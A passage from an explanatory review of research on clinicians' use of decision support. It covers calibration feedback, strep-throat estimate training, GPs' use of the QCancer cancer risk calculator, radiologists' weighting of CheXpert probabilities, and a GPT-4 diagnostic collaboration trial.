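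A general shift in confidence could explain both the success on easy cases and the failure on hard ones. If so, its effect on reliance would depend on the cases used for feedback. Doctors who had just failed a series of hard cases might accept more advice of every kind, including wrong advice that contradicted a correct diagnosis, while those who had just succeeded on easy cases might accept less. Neither change would help them identify the patients for whom the tool is right and they are wrong. These are predictions, because no one in these experiments had a tool to consult.

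The three experiments also did not test the treatment that worked on Sieck and Arkes's students. They gave participants feedback one case at a time, with no overall record to work through.

### Better estimates, similar prescribing

A doctor's confidence may affect her decisions. Kuhn and colleagues cite earlier research that linked overconfidence to fewer requests for diagnostic tests. But this link doesn't show that correcting a doctor's judgement will change what she decides.

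*You Can Lead a Horse to Water* (Poses, Cebul and Wigton, 1995) examined this with real patients. Doctors at university student health services had to decide whether to give antibiotics for sore throats. Antibiotics help most when the cause is streptococcal bacteria ("strep throat"), and the doctors had been overestimating how likely this was. Those at the Pennsylvania site received special training in estimating the probability, while those at the Nebraska site received a standard lecture.

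The training consisted of a one-hour lecture, three sessions of computer feedback, and monthly reports of the percentage of throat cultures that were positive (*Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks*, 1990). The program taught doctors a rule for predicting the probability of strep (Poses, *Controlled Trial Using Computerized Feedback to Improve Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, 1992). The US National Institutes of Health supported what appears to be the same project at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1980s. Under the project plan, the program would compare the doctor's probability for each simulated patient with a statistical model's estimate. After a series of patients, it would show graphs of how much weight the doctor and the model gave to each symptom or sign.

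The doctors therefore received much more than a report on their own accuracy. They learned from an algorithm but then saw patients without it, so it was not decision support.

The training markedly reduced the doctors' overestimation of strep. But the share of patients who received antibiotics went from 34.5% (100 of 290) before the training to 40% (90 of 225) after it. Prescribing also varied between doctors as much as before. In Nebraska, neither doctors' estimates nor their treatment decisions changed much.

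These figures are not good evidence that the training increased prescribing. If each patient counts as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 14. This makes a large fall unlikely, but the true uncertainty is greater because a small number of doctors probably made most of the decisions. The earlier reports on the training involved only 11 and 14 doctors.

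The design is also weak. Poses and colleagues analysed prescribing retrospectively, using data from a trial of the training. Each group had only one site, so any other change in Pennsylvania could have hidden an effect of the training. For example, prescribing might have risen because more of the later patients had severe symptoms, even as the training pulled it down. The researchers checked how treatment related to the clinical findings and found no major change after the training. That makes a change in the mix of patients a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out other local changes, and the Nebraska site can't show what would have happened in Pennsylvania without the training.

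### Why a decision might not follow the estimate

A doctor can change her estimate a great deal and still be right, by her own standards, to make the same decision. Suppose p is the probability that the patient has strep, B is the benefit of antibiotics to a patient who has it, and H is the harm to a patient who does not. Treatment is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

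p > H / (B + H)

If the benefit of treatment is four times the harm, the threshold for prescribing is a 1/5, or 20%, chance of strep. A doctor who has learned to estimate a patient's chance at 30% instead of 60% should still prescribe.

A threshold of this size is plausible. *Selective Testing for Streptococcal Pharyngitis* (1987) cites an analysis of the costs of testing, treatment and complications. When tests were cheap and the risk of rheumatic fever was relatively high, the least expensive policy was to treat everyone if more than 20% of cultures were positive, treat no one if fewer than 5% were, and test everyone if the rate was in between.

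Thresholds may not be the whole explanation, though. If doctors' estimates fall markedly across hundreds of patients, at least some should drop below the prescribing threshold. Prescribing would stay level only if few estimates were near the threshold or if doctors lowered it along with their estimates.

Alternatively, doctors may not base their prescriptions on a probability. A doctor who sees an inflamed throat and a fever may prescribe out of habit, and give a probability only because a researcher has asked for one. If so, teaching her to estimate the probability more accurately would not change what she prescribes. This would fit the finding that clinical signs were related to treatment in much the same way before and after the training, but that finding doesn't show how the doctors were thinking.

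Doctors' beliefs about the treatment may also matter. Brehaut, Poses and colleagues (2007), in *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, proposed that doctors overprescribe for sore throats because they overestimate the benefits of antibiotics and underestimate the harms. In the formula above, B would be too large and H too small, and teaching doctors about p would not correct either. This was a hypothesis in a plan for surveys of Canadian doctors, so it is not evidence about what happened in Pennsylvania. Doctors may also prescribe antibiotics to avoid an argument with patients who expect them, even when they are less sure that the drugs are needed.

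The Pennsylvania doctors may also have had less prescribing to eliminate than the overestimates suggest. Brehaut and colleagues cite a study in which doctors prescribed antibiotics for 57% to 74% of patients with sore throats. The Pennsylvania doctors' rate was already well below that before their training, although the patients may not have been comparable.

The same obstacles could limit the effect of a risk calculator. A doctor might fully accept the calculator's figure and still treat the patient as before, so an experiment that measures only the weight of advice could overestimate the tool's influence on care.

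### The feedback that doctors normally get

Outside these experiments, clinicians rarely receive feedback on their diagnoses, especially the wrong ones, and they often take silence to mean they were right, according to Staal and colleagues. If a patient recovers without treatment or goes to another hospital, the first doctor has no reason to reconsider the diagnosis. Staal and colleagues mention proposals for hospitals to send the final diagnosis back to the clinician who first saw the patient.

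Some doctors receive report cards. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of surgeons who see how their patients' death rates compare with their colleagues', and cite evidence that a quarterly report card improved the quality of colonoscopies. They write that no such cards yet existed for improving diagnosis. A diagnostic report card would summarize many cases, like the calibration graphs that Sieck and Arkes used, but it would also need to record the doctor's confidence in each one.

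The most common formal system is audit and feedback, in which a health service measures a professional's practice, compares it with a standard or target, and reports the result to that person. This description comes from *Audit and feedback*, the latest review on the subject from Cochrane, an organization that compiles evidence on health care. The review covers 292 randomized studies, and doctors received the feedback in 237 of them. Prescribing was one of the most common subjects of the feedback. The reviewers judged 46% of the studies to have a low risk of bias and 39% to have a high risk.

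Audit and feedback usually produces small gains. *Methods used to design audit and feedback interventions to change clinical practice* reports a typical improvement of 2.7% in compliance with the desired practice, with the middle half of results ranging from no improvement to 8.6%. In a separate review of attempts to reduce low-value care, *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, audit and feedback multiplied the odds of such care by 0.82 across six studies (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00). If 40% of patients were receiving low-value care, this would reduce the figure to about 35%. The reviewers had low certainty in the estimate, and the studies varied so much that a new programme could plausibly have no effect or increase low-value care.

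The design of feedback seems to affect how well it works. OHRI, a Canadian research institute whose members contributed to the Cochrane review, reports that it helps to give people their own figures instead of their team's, choose measures with plenty of room for improvement, involve respected colleagues, and compare people with the best performers. Brehaut and colleagues add that personalized feedback had been "somewhat effective" in reducing antibiotic use, but that it took a lot of work and nobody knew how long the change lasted.

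Audit and feedback avoids one of the difficulties in the sore-throat study because it directly targets the decision. A doctor can learn that she prescribes more antibiotics than her colleagues without first learning to estimate the probability of strep. But the usual audit doesn't show her how often her diagnoses are right, or whether she is right when she feels sure. She would need that information to judge when to overrule a tool.

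### The trial that nobody appears to have run

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to receive feedback on their own accuracy and then measured how much they relied on an algorithm, though one may be under way or unpublished. For now, the idea that calibration feedback would improve clinicians' use of decision support rests on combining experiments that each tested only part of it.

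The lay experiments by Sieck and Arkes and by Ma and colleagues come closest, but their results were too mixed to fill the gap.

In the closest study of clinicians, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, researchers at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan divided 20 physicians into two groups of ten. One group had to judge whether the AI's diagnostic suggestions were correct, but received no feedback on its own accuracy, so the study did not test the effect of such feedback. That group diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, though a study this small could detect only a large effect.

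The physicians who judged the AI were right about it in 123 of 200 cases (61.5%). They made the correct diagnosis in 54.5% of those cases, compared with 20.8% of the cases where they misjudged the AI. This link would probably exist even if judging the AI did nothing to help, because a physician who already knows what is wrong with the patient can easily tell whether the AI is right. It therefore doesn't show that learning to judge the AI would improve diagnosis.

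Other research has focused on what clinicians know about the tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 that reported on whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. It lists explanations, signals of the AI's certainty and feedback on the system's performance among the influences on this match, but not clinicians' knowledge of their own performance.

A trial using existing methods could fill the gap. Clinicians would judge a mixture of easy and hard cases without the tool, stating their confidence each time. One randomly chosen group would then work through a summary of their own confidence and accuracy, another would learn only their percentage correct, and a control group would learn neither. All three groups would then judge new cases, first without the tool and again after seeing its advice. The researchers would count separately how often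 clinicians adopted correct advice and how often they kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong. They would also need to record what clinicians decided to do for each patient, since the Pennsylvania doctors changed their estimates without changing their prescribing.

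## General practitioners given a cancer risk calculator

A British experiment showed GPs an algorithm's cancer risk figure while they were deciding, whereas the doctors in the sore-throat study learned from an algorithm and then treated patients without it. The experiment recorded the GPs' risk estimates and referral decisions before and after they saw the figure. Pálfi and colleagues analysed the estimates in one paper, and Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) analysed the decisions in another, *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*. The patients were hypothetical, so this is evidence about how GPs judge written cases.

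### The task

Each of the 157 GPs read descriptions of 20 patients with possible symptoms of colorectal cancer, in two sessions of ten at least a day apart. For each patient, the GP typed in how many of 100 similar people would have the cancer and gave a range they were almost certain contained that number. The GP also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to make an urgent referral, which gets a patient to a specialist within two weeks. The GP then saw the case again with an estimate from QCancer, which the researchers did not name. GPs could revise their answers but had to retype even the ones they kept, so keeping an answer took as much effort as changing it.

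QCancer's estimates ranged from 0.6% to 57%, and half were below about 4%. The descriptions contained almost no medical information beyond what QCancer uses, so the GPs had little reason to think they knew something it didn't include. Pálfi and colleagues therefore argue that the best weight of advice here was close to 1. It could be lower in a real consultation, where a GP can examine the patient and ask more questions.

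The experiment also judged the GPs' answers against QCancer's figure. Since no patient had a real diagnosis that could prove the calculator wrong, the experiment could detect under-reliance but not over-reliance.

### How far the estimates moved

GPs' first estimates differed from the calculator's by an average of 16.5 percentage points, and their final estimates differed by 6.4 points. The first estimates were too high in 70% of responses and too low in 23%.

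The GPs' average weight of advice, 0.54, was high compared with earlier research. Pálfi and colleagues cite experiments in which lay volunteers often gave advice a weight between 0.2 and 0.45, and another in which national security professionals gave algorithms a weight of 0.15 to 0.30. But the GPs may have been unusually receptive. They came from a list of 400 who had taken part in the research group's earlier studies, and they knew when they signed up that this one was about algorithms.

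One might expect doctors to dismiss a calculator that contradicts them outright. In an earlier study of 15 GPs in consultations with actors, experienced doctors claimed to do this. If people reject advice that is far from their own view, their estimates should move most when the gap is moderate and less when it is very wide. Pálfi and colleagues tested for this by fitting a curve to the amount of movement. Leaving aside a constant and a term for the information GPs received, it was:

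Movement towards the calculator = 0.78d − 0.002d²

Here d is the gap in percentage points between the GP's first estimate and the calculator's. Because of the negative term, each extra point of gap adds a little less movement than the one before. It adds about 0.74 points when the gap is 10 and about 0.58 when it is 50. The curve would turn downwards only beyond a gap of 195 points, and the widest possible gap is 100, so GPs kept moving further as the disagreement grew.

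Pálfi and colleagues interpret the bend as a sign that GPs may somewhat discount very distant advice. Their averages make this even less of a concern. GPs closed 62% of the total distance between their estimates and the calculator's (10.2 of 16.5 points), more than the average weight of 54%. That can only happen if they tended to give the calculator more weight when the gap was wide. Perhaps they often ignored gaps of a point or two, which would lower the average weight without leaving their estimates far from the calculator's.

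Neither result shows that GPs were more willing to change their estimates because those estimates were further from the calculator's. The researchers did not control the gaps, which depended on the GPs' first estimates, and a GP who put a 2% risk at 50% may have been guessing and welcomed help.

GPs who gave a narrower range around their first estimate changed it less after seeing the calculator's result, which fits the theory that confident people take less advice. But a GP who first says 40% will probably give a wider range than one who says 2%, and will usually be further above the calculator's figure. The analysis did not adjust for the gap between the GP's estimate and the calculator's, so it can't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of that gap.

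### Telling doctors that the tool is accurate

The researchers gave 80 of the GPs a description of how QCancer's developers had built and tested it and how accurate it was. Of these GPs, 90% said they would trust QCancer. At the end of the study, their opinion of it was about a third of a point more favourable than the other GPs' on a seven-point scale.

The description had no detectable effect on referrals. After adjusting for the gap between the GP's estimate and the calculator's, it moved estimates by only an extra 0.4 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.9). Pálfi and colleagues call this evidence of no effect, but it only just qualifies by their own measure, and a simpler analysis without the adjustment gave weak evidence of an effect. It is safer to conclude that any effect was small compared with the 10 points that GPs moved on average.

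This may be because most GPs already thought well of such calculators. How people learn about an adviser's accuracy may also matter. Pálfi and colleagues cite a general-knowledge experiment in which participants gave a weight of 0.52 to good advisers and 0.26 to poor ones. These participants had seen the right answers as they went along, whereas the GPs had only read a description. The GPs also received no figures on their own accuracy to compare with the calculator's.

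### Why referrals changed less

GPs changed how inclined they were to refer in 26% of responses, but switched between referring and not referring in only 95 of 3,140 responses (3%). A ten-point change in estimated risk was associated with a change of only about 0.16 on the five-point referral scale.

Kostopoulou and colleagues compared these decisions with a 3% risk threshold set by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England. They counted a decision as appropriate if the GP was likely to refer a patient whose calculated risk was at least 3%, or unlikely to refer one below it. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 63.1% to 68.4%. Uncertain responses counted as inappropriate, so some of that gain came from GPs who had been uncertain. With uncertain responses excluded, the share rose from 75.2% to 77.5%.

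As with the sore throats, this is partly because an estimate can fall a long way without crossing the threshold. The averages for the responses in which GPs changed their rating illustrate this.

| | Became more inclined to refer | Became less inclined to refer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of responses | 327 | 481 |
| GP's first estimate | 12.4% | 22.6% |
| Calculator's estimate | 31.2% | 3.5% |
| GP's final estimate | 27.5% | 7.6% |

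Even the GPs who became less inclined to refer ended with an average estimate of 7.6%, more than twice the threshold.

Few GPs seem to have been applying the 3% threshold. The researchers did not tell them about it, and NICE's guidelines are written as rules about ages and symptoms that do not explicitly mention it. Of the 94 GPs who left comments at the end, only four mentioned the figure. The study therefore measured agreement with a rule many participants may not have known.

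### Bad news counts for more than good news

The calculator influenced GPs' referral ratings more when it gave a higher risk than they had estimated. The odds that a GP would change their rating were almost three times as high after an underestimate as after an overestimate, even though GPs had more room to lower their ratings than to raise them. They had initially rated themselves likely or highly likely to refer in 69% of responses. The counts in the table imply that GPs changed their rating after roughly 46% of underestimates and 22% of overestimates, assuming nearly all the changes were in the calculator's direction. (The paper's text gives a different split between the two kinds of change, but the table's counts fit the reported odds.)

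Kostopoulou and colleagues attribute the difference to caution, and some GPs gave the same explanation. One wrote that a low figure "doesn't really influence if I change my answers", but that a high one does.

Caution is reasonable because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary referral, and the 3% threshold already allows for this. A GP who applies the threshold and also disregards reassuring figures is in effect counting the danger of a missed cancer twice. At a 3% risk, GPs refer about 33 people to find one cancer. By the earlier formula for when treatment is worthwhile, this threshold implies that referring someone with cancer does about 32 times as much good as referring someone without it does harm.

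*Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up that looked at these values directly in 200 GPs who had not taken part in the first experiment. The researchers gave each GP nine written cases and also asked how many referrals of people without cancer would be acceptable for each cancer found. The median answer was 33, which implies a threshold very close to NICE's, but 17% of the GPs would accept 90 or more. GPs who thought missing a cancer was much worse than over-referring were more likely to refer, and the researchers found no evidence that seeing the calculator's figure weakened the influence of the GPs' values.

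Kostopoulou and colleagues had suggested another possible explanation for the small change in referrals: typing in a numerical estimate first might tie GPs to their initial decision. In the follow-up, GPs instead rated their likelihood of referring and then described the risk in words, as negligible, low, medium or high. They still left their referral rating unchanged 75% of the time, almost the same as before. This makes the typed number a less likely explanation, although these GPs had also committed to an answer before seeing the calculator's. Appropriate decisions rose from 68.7% to 74.7%, mainly because GPs became less uncertain and more willing not to refer. Without the uncertain responses, the rise was only from 84.6% to 86.5% and was not statistically significant.

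### Better first guesses

In the first experiment, the estimates GPs made before seeing the calculator's figure for each patient also improved, from an average of 17.3 points away from QCancer's in the first session to 15.7 points away in the second. Easier cases in the second session can't explain this, because the researchers varied which set of ten cases came first and randomised the order within each set.

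Kostopoulou and colleagues think the GPs were learning how symptoms and risk factors combine, and that the break between sessions helped them retain what they learned. Several GPs also commented that they had learned something. If so, the calculator was providing a form of feedback, although nobody had set out to teach them. This could be more efficient than outcome feedback, which the GPs did not get because they never found out who had cancer. A doctor would need to follow about 33 patients with a 3% risk to expect to see one cancer, whereas the calculator shows the 3% immediately. However, doctors would also learn the calculator's errors.

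The improvement was small, however, and may not mean that GPs learned which symptoms matter. Most of their first estimates were too high, so they could have moved closer to the calculator's by lowering all of them. Suppose the calculator gives three patients risks of 1%, 5% and 30%, and a GP estimates 15%, 20% and 45%. Subtracting 12 percentage points from each estimate would reduce her average error from about 15 points to under 3.

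Anchoring could also explain the improvement, because a number someone has just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. Half of the calculator's figures were below about 4%, so anchoring would often have lowered high guesses. The improvement appeared mainly in the second session, when the effect of the previous day's numbers should have faded, but GPs were seeing new figures throughout that session. They may also have become more used to giving percentages. Every GP saw the calculator's figures, so there was no comparison group to show how much practice alone would have helped.

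Because the cases appeared in random order, the existing data can be used to look for anchoring. If GPs were anchoring on the calculator's figures, their first estimate for a patient should be higher after seeing 40% for the previous patient than after seeing 2%. If they were learning about symptoms, the previous figure should matter little, and their first estimates should increasingly rank patients as the calculator does. Lowering every estimate by the same amount would not change the ranking.

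A new experiment could settle the question more firmly by giving some GPs the correct figures, some no figures, and some the same figures attached to the wrong patients. The mismatched figures would have the same average and range, so they could cause anchoring or a general lowering of estimates but teach nothing useful about symptoms. The researchers would have to tell those GPs about the mismatch afterwards. A few weeks later, all the GPs would assess new patients without the calculator. If those who had seen the correct figures ranked the patients best, they must have learned something about symptoms. The test cases should come from real patients with known diagnoses, so that GPs would gain no credit for reproducing the calculator's mistakes.

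No trial since 2023 appears to have used a cancer calculator to train doctors' estimates, although Kostopoulou and colleagues recommended exploring the idea. Their follow-up tested GPs' values instead of training. An online course described in *Primary care online training on multifactorial breast cancer risk* increased British primary care staff's knowledge and their confidence in using a risk tool, but these gains do not show that staff estimated risk more accurately.

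### Calculators in real consultations

The experiment showed every GP the calculator's figure, but many GPs don't have such a tool or don't use it. Only 47 of the 157 participants said their record system included a cancer risk calculator. Of those, 4 always used it, 24 sometimes did and 19 never did.

A national survey in 2017 found a similar pattern. *Availability and use of cancer decision-support tools* (Price, Spencer and colleagues, 2019) reports that 36.6% of responding practices had a paper or electronic cancer tool, but only 16.7% had a GP with access who was likely to use it. Among 58 GPs with the electronic version, 39 said they were unlikely or very unlikely to consult it about a patient with possible cancer symptoms. Only nine of the 58 had had any training in it. Just 10.3% of invited GPs replied. They reported their intentions, so the survey can't show how often anyone opened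 the tool.

Price and colleagues found no clear difference in urgent referral rates between English practices with and without a tool. Many GPs with access to a tool did not use it, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of using one.

Some newer systems display a warning automatically, so GPs do not have to remember to open them. Researchers have tested such tools in English practices in the ERICA trial. *Protocol for a pragmatic cluster randomised controlled trial assessing the clinical effectiveness* (Hamilton, Mounce and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to randomly assign practices to tools for six common cancer sites or to usual care. The tools identify patients whose records suggest at least a 2% risk of cancer.

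*Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration*, an observational study of 13 of these practices, found that consultations lasted about four minutes longer when a tool was activated. The study adjusted for several differences between consultations, but patients who trigger a cancer warning may have more complicated problems anyway. Whole sessions were not detectably longer. In interviews reported in *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools*, GPs from the trial liked the principle of the tools but said that consultations became more complex and that they had less freedom in making decisions and talking to patients.

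## Radiologists combining their own reading with an AI's probability

The GPs who saw QCancer's figure were working from written descriptions of patients and had almost no information that the calculator lacked, so they would have done best to adopt its figure. A radiologist, by contrast, can look at the X-ray herself and may also know that the patient has had a cough for a week. An AI model that only has the image might be more accurate than she is on average and still lack some of her information, so the best estimate should combine her judgment with the model's probability.

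In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists combine their own reading with an AI's probability. The paper's first version, from 2023, covered 180 radiologists, and the latest covers 227.

### The experiment

Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read images remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used AI tools before. All of them read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past Stanford patients. The work was familiar to them, but nobody's care depended on their answers.

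The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's output added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model that estimates the probability of chest conditions from the image alone. Before they started, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients.

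For each condition, the radiologist marked a probability on a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood) and an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest. Most radiologists saw each patient once, but 68 read the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how each person's estimate changed.

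Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital to assess every patient. They counted a finding as present if the radiologists' average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this study therefore means agreement with that panel, and anything the AI detected that all five experts missed would count as a mistake.

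### Better advice, no better readings

The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling patients with a finding from those without. Its area under the curve was 0.85, which means that if you picked one patient of each kind at random, it would give the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time. A formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's own reached 0.88, so using both could be more accurate than using the AI alone.

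The radiologists didn't get that gain. Seeing the AI's output shrank the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. But their answers were no closer to the experts' on average, and they took about 4% longer per case.

The clinical history reduced the average error by 4%. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks. They may be right, but the test is biased towards that conclusion because the five experts had read the same history. Even a misleading history could have drawn the radiologists towards the experts' opinion.

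The AI had no effect on average because its gains and losses cancelled out. It helped when it gave a probability near zero and did harm when it gave a middling one. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. An ideal reader would not show this pattern, because she could always disregard the AI's output and so would never do worse on average with it.

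### How an ideal reader would combine the two

The researchers compared the radiologists with someone who follows the rules of probability exactly. The calculation is easier with odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4.

The ideal reader starts with the odds from her own reading. She then asks how much more likely the AI's output would be if the finding were present than if it were absent, given what she has already seen. That number is the likelihood ratio, and she multiplies her odds by it:

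New odds = own odds × likelihood ratio

How much the AI's probability adds depends on what the radiologist has already seen, because both readings are based on the same image. If a shadow has already made her suspicious, and the same shadow caused the AI's high probability, that probability gives her less information than it would give someone who had not seen the X-ray.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. It also allows each source of information to have a weight:

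log(reported odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio)

For the ideal reader, both weights are 1. If b, the weight on the AI's probability, is smaller than d, the weight on the radiologist's own reading, she gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading. If she works out the likelihood ratio as though she had never seen the image, she treats overlapping evidence as independent.

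The researchers estimated these quantities from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients both ways. The best-fitting version of the model included both errors. The weight on the AI (b) was 0.26, the weight on the radiologist's own reading (d) was 0.88, and the likelihood ratio did not account for the overlap.

### Counting the same shadow twice

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients have a lung condition. A radiologist finds the X-ray suspicious for 160 of the 200 who have it and for 160 of the 800 who do not. A patient whose X-ray she finds suspicious therefore has a 50% chance of having the condition, or odds of 1.

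Suppose the AI is exactly as good, flagging 80% of patients who have the condition and 20% of those who do not. Its flag has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. If she treats the flag as independent evidence, her odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and she becomes 80% sure.

But the radiologist and the AI often mistake the same harmless shadows for the condition. Suppose that among the 320 X-rays she finds suspicious, the AI flags 144 of the 160 patients with the condition and 96 of the 160 without it. The chance that a patient flagged by both has the condition is then 144 out of 240, or 60%. The correct likelihood ratio for the AI's flag is (144/160) / (96/160), or only 1.5. Her estimate was 20 percentage points too high because she counted some of the same evidence twice.

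If she underweighted the AI in this case, giving it a weight of 0.26, she would multiply her odds by 4 to the power of 0.26, which is about 1.4, and end up at 59%, almost exactly right. So the estimate of 0.26 doesn't by itself show that radiologists undervalue the AI, because someone who understood the overlap would also discount the simple ratio. A version of the model that allows for the overlap provides better evidence that they do. It gave a weight of 0.53, still well below 1, although it fitted the data worse.

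The two errors don't always cancel, because ignoring the overlap can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives a middling output for 100 of the 1,000 patients, and 30 of those 100 have the condition. This is above the 20% rate among all patients, so on its own the output is mild evidence of the condition. But suppose the radiologist was suspicious about 50 of those 100, and only 20 of the 50 have it. Their chance of having it is 40%, lower than the 50% she started with, because patients with harmless shadows often get a middling output. She should lower her estimate, but if she treats the output as new evidence she will raise it. Giving the output little weight makes this mistake smaller but doesn't correct it.

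Underweighting alone can't produce this mistake. A radiologist who undervalues the AI but allows for the overlap adjusts her estimate in the right direction, though not far enough, so she still benefits. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how ignoring the overlap would affect them, and compared what happened when radiologists saw the AI's output with what an ideal reader would have achieved.

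| Effect of treating the AI as independent evidence | Share of readings | Change in radiologists' error | Change in an ideal reader's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Right direction, but further than the evidence supports | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 point |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

The three changes in the radiologists' error almost exactly cancel out when each is weighted by its share, which explains how the radiologists could use the AI's output without becoming more accurate.

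Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's probability was near zero. This doesn't fit the rival explanation that they fear being blamed for a missed finding, and so let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them. Still, the researchers had not specified this modelling in advance, and it describes how the radiologists' answers changed, not how they were thinking. Individuals also varied a good deal, and 48% of them improved when they had the AI's output.

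### Dividing the cases

If radiologists misuse the AI's output, it may be better not to show it to them. The researchers used the AI's probability for each case to work out whether the decision should be made by the AI, a radiologist without the AI's output, or a radiologist with it.

When the AI's probability was near zero, the AI alone agreed with the experts more often than radiologists who could see its output. When the probability was middling, radiologists did better than the AI, and did best without seeing its output. Showing them the output didn't save time either. In both situations, it was usually best to have either the AI or the radiologist work alone.

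How cases should be divided between radiologists and the AI depends on how costly a missed finding is. The researchers priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and estimated from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm was half as bad as a miss. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case of possible airspace opacity. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. Compared with having radiologists read everything, the most accurate division results in fewer costly errors and saves about $4.90 per patient.

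That saving is probably too optimistic for an ordinary radiology department. The analysis considers one finding at a time, but the AI's prediction might be confident for airspace opacity and uncertain for the heart, so someone would have to look at the X-ray anyway. Radiologists who received only the cases with uncertain predictions would soon notice, and might read them differently. The costs also leave out how jurors might view a missed finding on an X-ray that no person had read.

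Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, has also argued for clearly separating the roles of the radiologist and the AI within a case, in a 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). In one arrangement described in AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, the AI prepares the clinical background from the patient's records and the radiologist then interprets the image. In another, the radiologist records detailed findings and the AI turns them into a structured conclusion. These arrangements keep a person involved in every case, so they don't offer the same savings, but the radiologist never has to weigh her own probability against the AI's.

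Alternatively, the radiologist could give her probability without seeing the AI's, and a formula could combine the two, allowing for the overlap. The combined score of 0.88 suggests that this could beat either alone. UCSF's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* reports similar results from a simulation that pooled diagnoses from physicians and five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, all-physician groups, or all-model groups. But a radiologist must still read every X-ray. She might also exaggerate her probability if she knew that a formula would dilute it, a problem that Agarwal and colleagues left for later research.

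### What could change the conclusion

The argument for dividing cases between radiologists and the AI depends on radiologists making the two errors. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would be best served by a radiologist who could see the AI's output. The AI would still decide some cases alone, but mainly to save time where a radiologist would have agreed with it.

Training might correct the errors, and some indirect evidence suggests that calibration would help. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed the same 227 radiologists and measured the gap between each one's average confidence and accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap improved more with the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on belief updating, also found that people gave AI advice less weight when they were more confident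 in their own assessment.

Neither result shows that calibration feedback would make radiologists better at using the AI, because Martin compared people who already differed and gave them no feedback. Such feedback also seems better suited to correcting the underweighting than the neglect of overlap, because it would not show a radiologist how often she and the AI are wrong about the same X-rays. To learn that, she would need outcome feedback on cases where she and the AI had agreed. Seeing 50 examples of the AI's output was evidently not enough for the radiologists in this experiment.

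A different tool or way of presenting it might also help. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports on 11 radiologists and an AI model that supported one another in reading scans. Averaged over the radiologists and the model, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.17 without support to 0.33 with it. The group was small, but the result shows that seeing an AI's answer doesn't have to make a specialist's confidence less informative.

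### Two opinions and a synthesis

The clearest evidence against keeping clinicians and AI apart is a trial in which clinicians improved when they and an AI worked on the same cases. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave written cases to 70 American physicians, almost all in internal medicine. The physicians listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and the next steps. They worked with a version of the language model GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse each case and set out where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's. The physician could then question it.

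In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources such as reference works, then consulted the AI and revised their answers. The average score was 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI's analysis came first and 82% when it came second.

The rise from 75% to 82% came from the same physicians reconsidering the same cases, so some of it could be due to a second look. The comparison between 75% and 85% avoids that problem because the researchers assigned the physicians to groups at random.

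The AI alone averaged 87%. (The abstract gives 90%, which appears to be the median.) The 87% was not statistically different from the physicians' scores with AI, but the trial was small. The trial shows that physicians can gain a good deal from an AI's analysis, but not that they added anything to it, which they would have to do for the combination to be more accurate than the AI alone.

The results weaken one common argument for AI working alone. In an earlier trial that used the same written cases, physicians with ordinary GPT-4 did not do significantly better than those without it, although the model alone had a median score of 92%. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to how they designed the collaboration. Comparing separate trials can't prove this, since GPT-4 and physicians' experience with such tools had both changed in between, but it suggests that the earlier failure was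 not inevitable.

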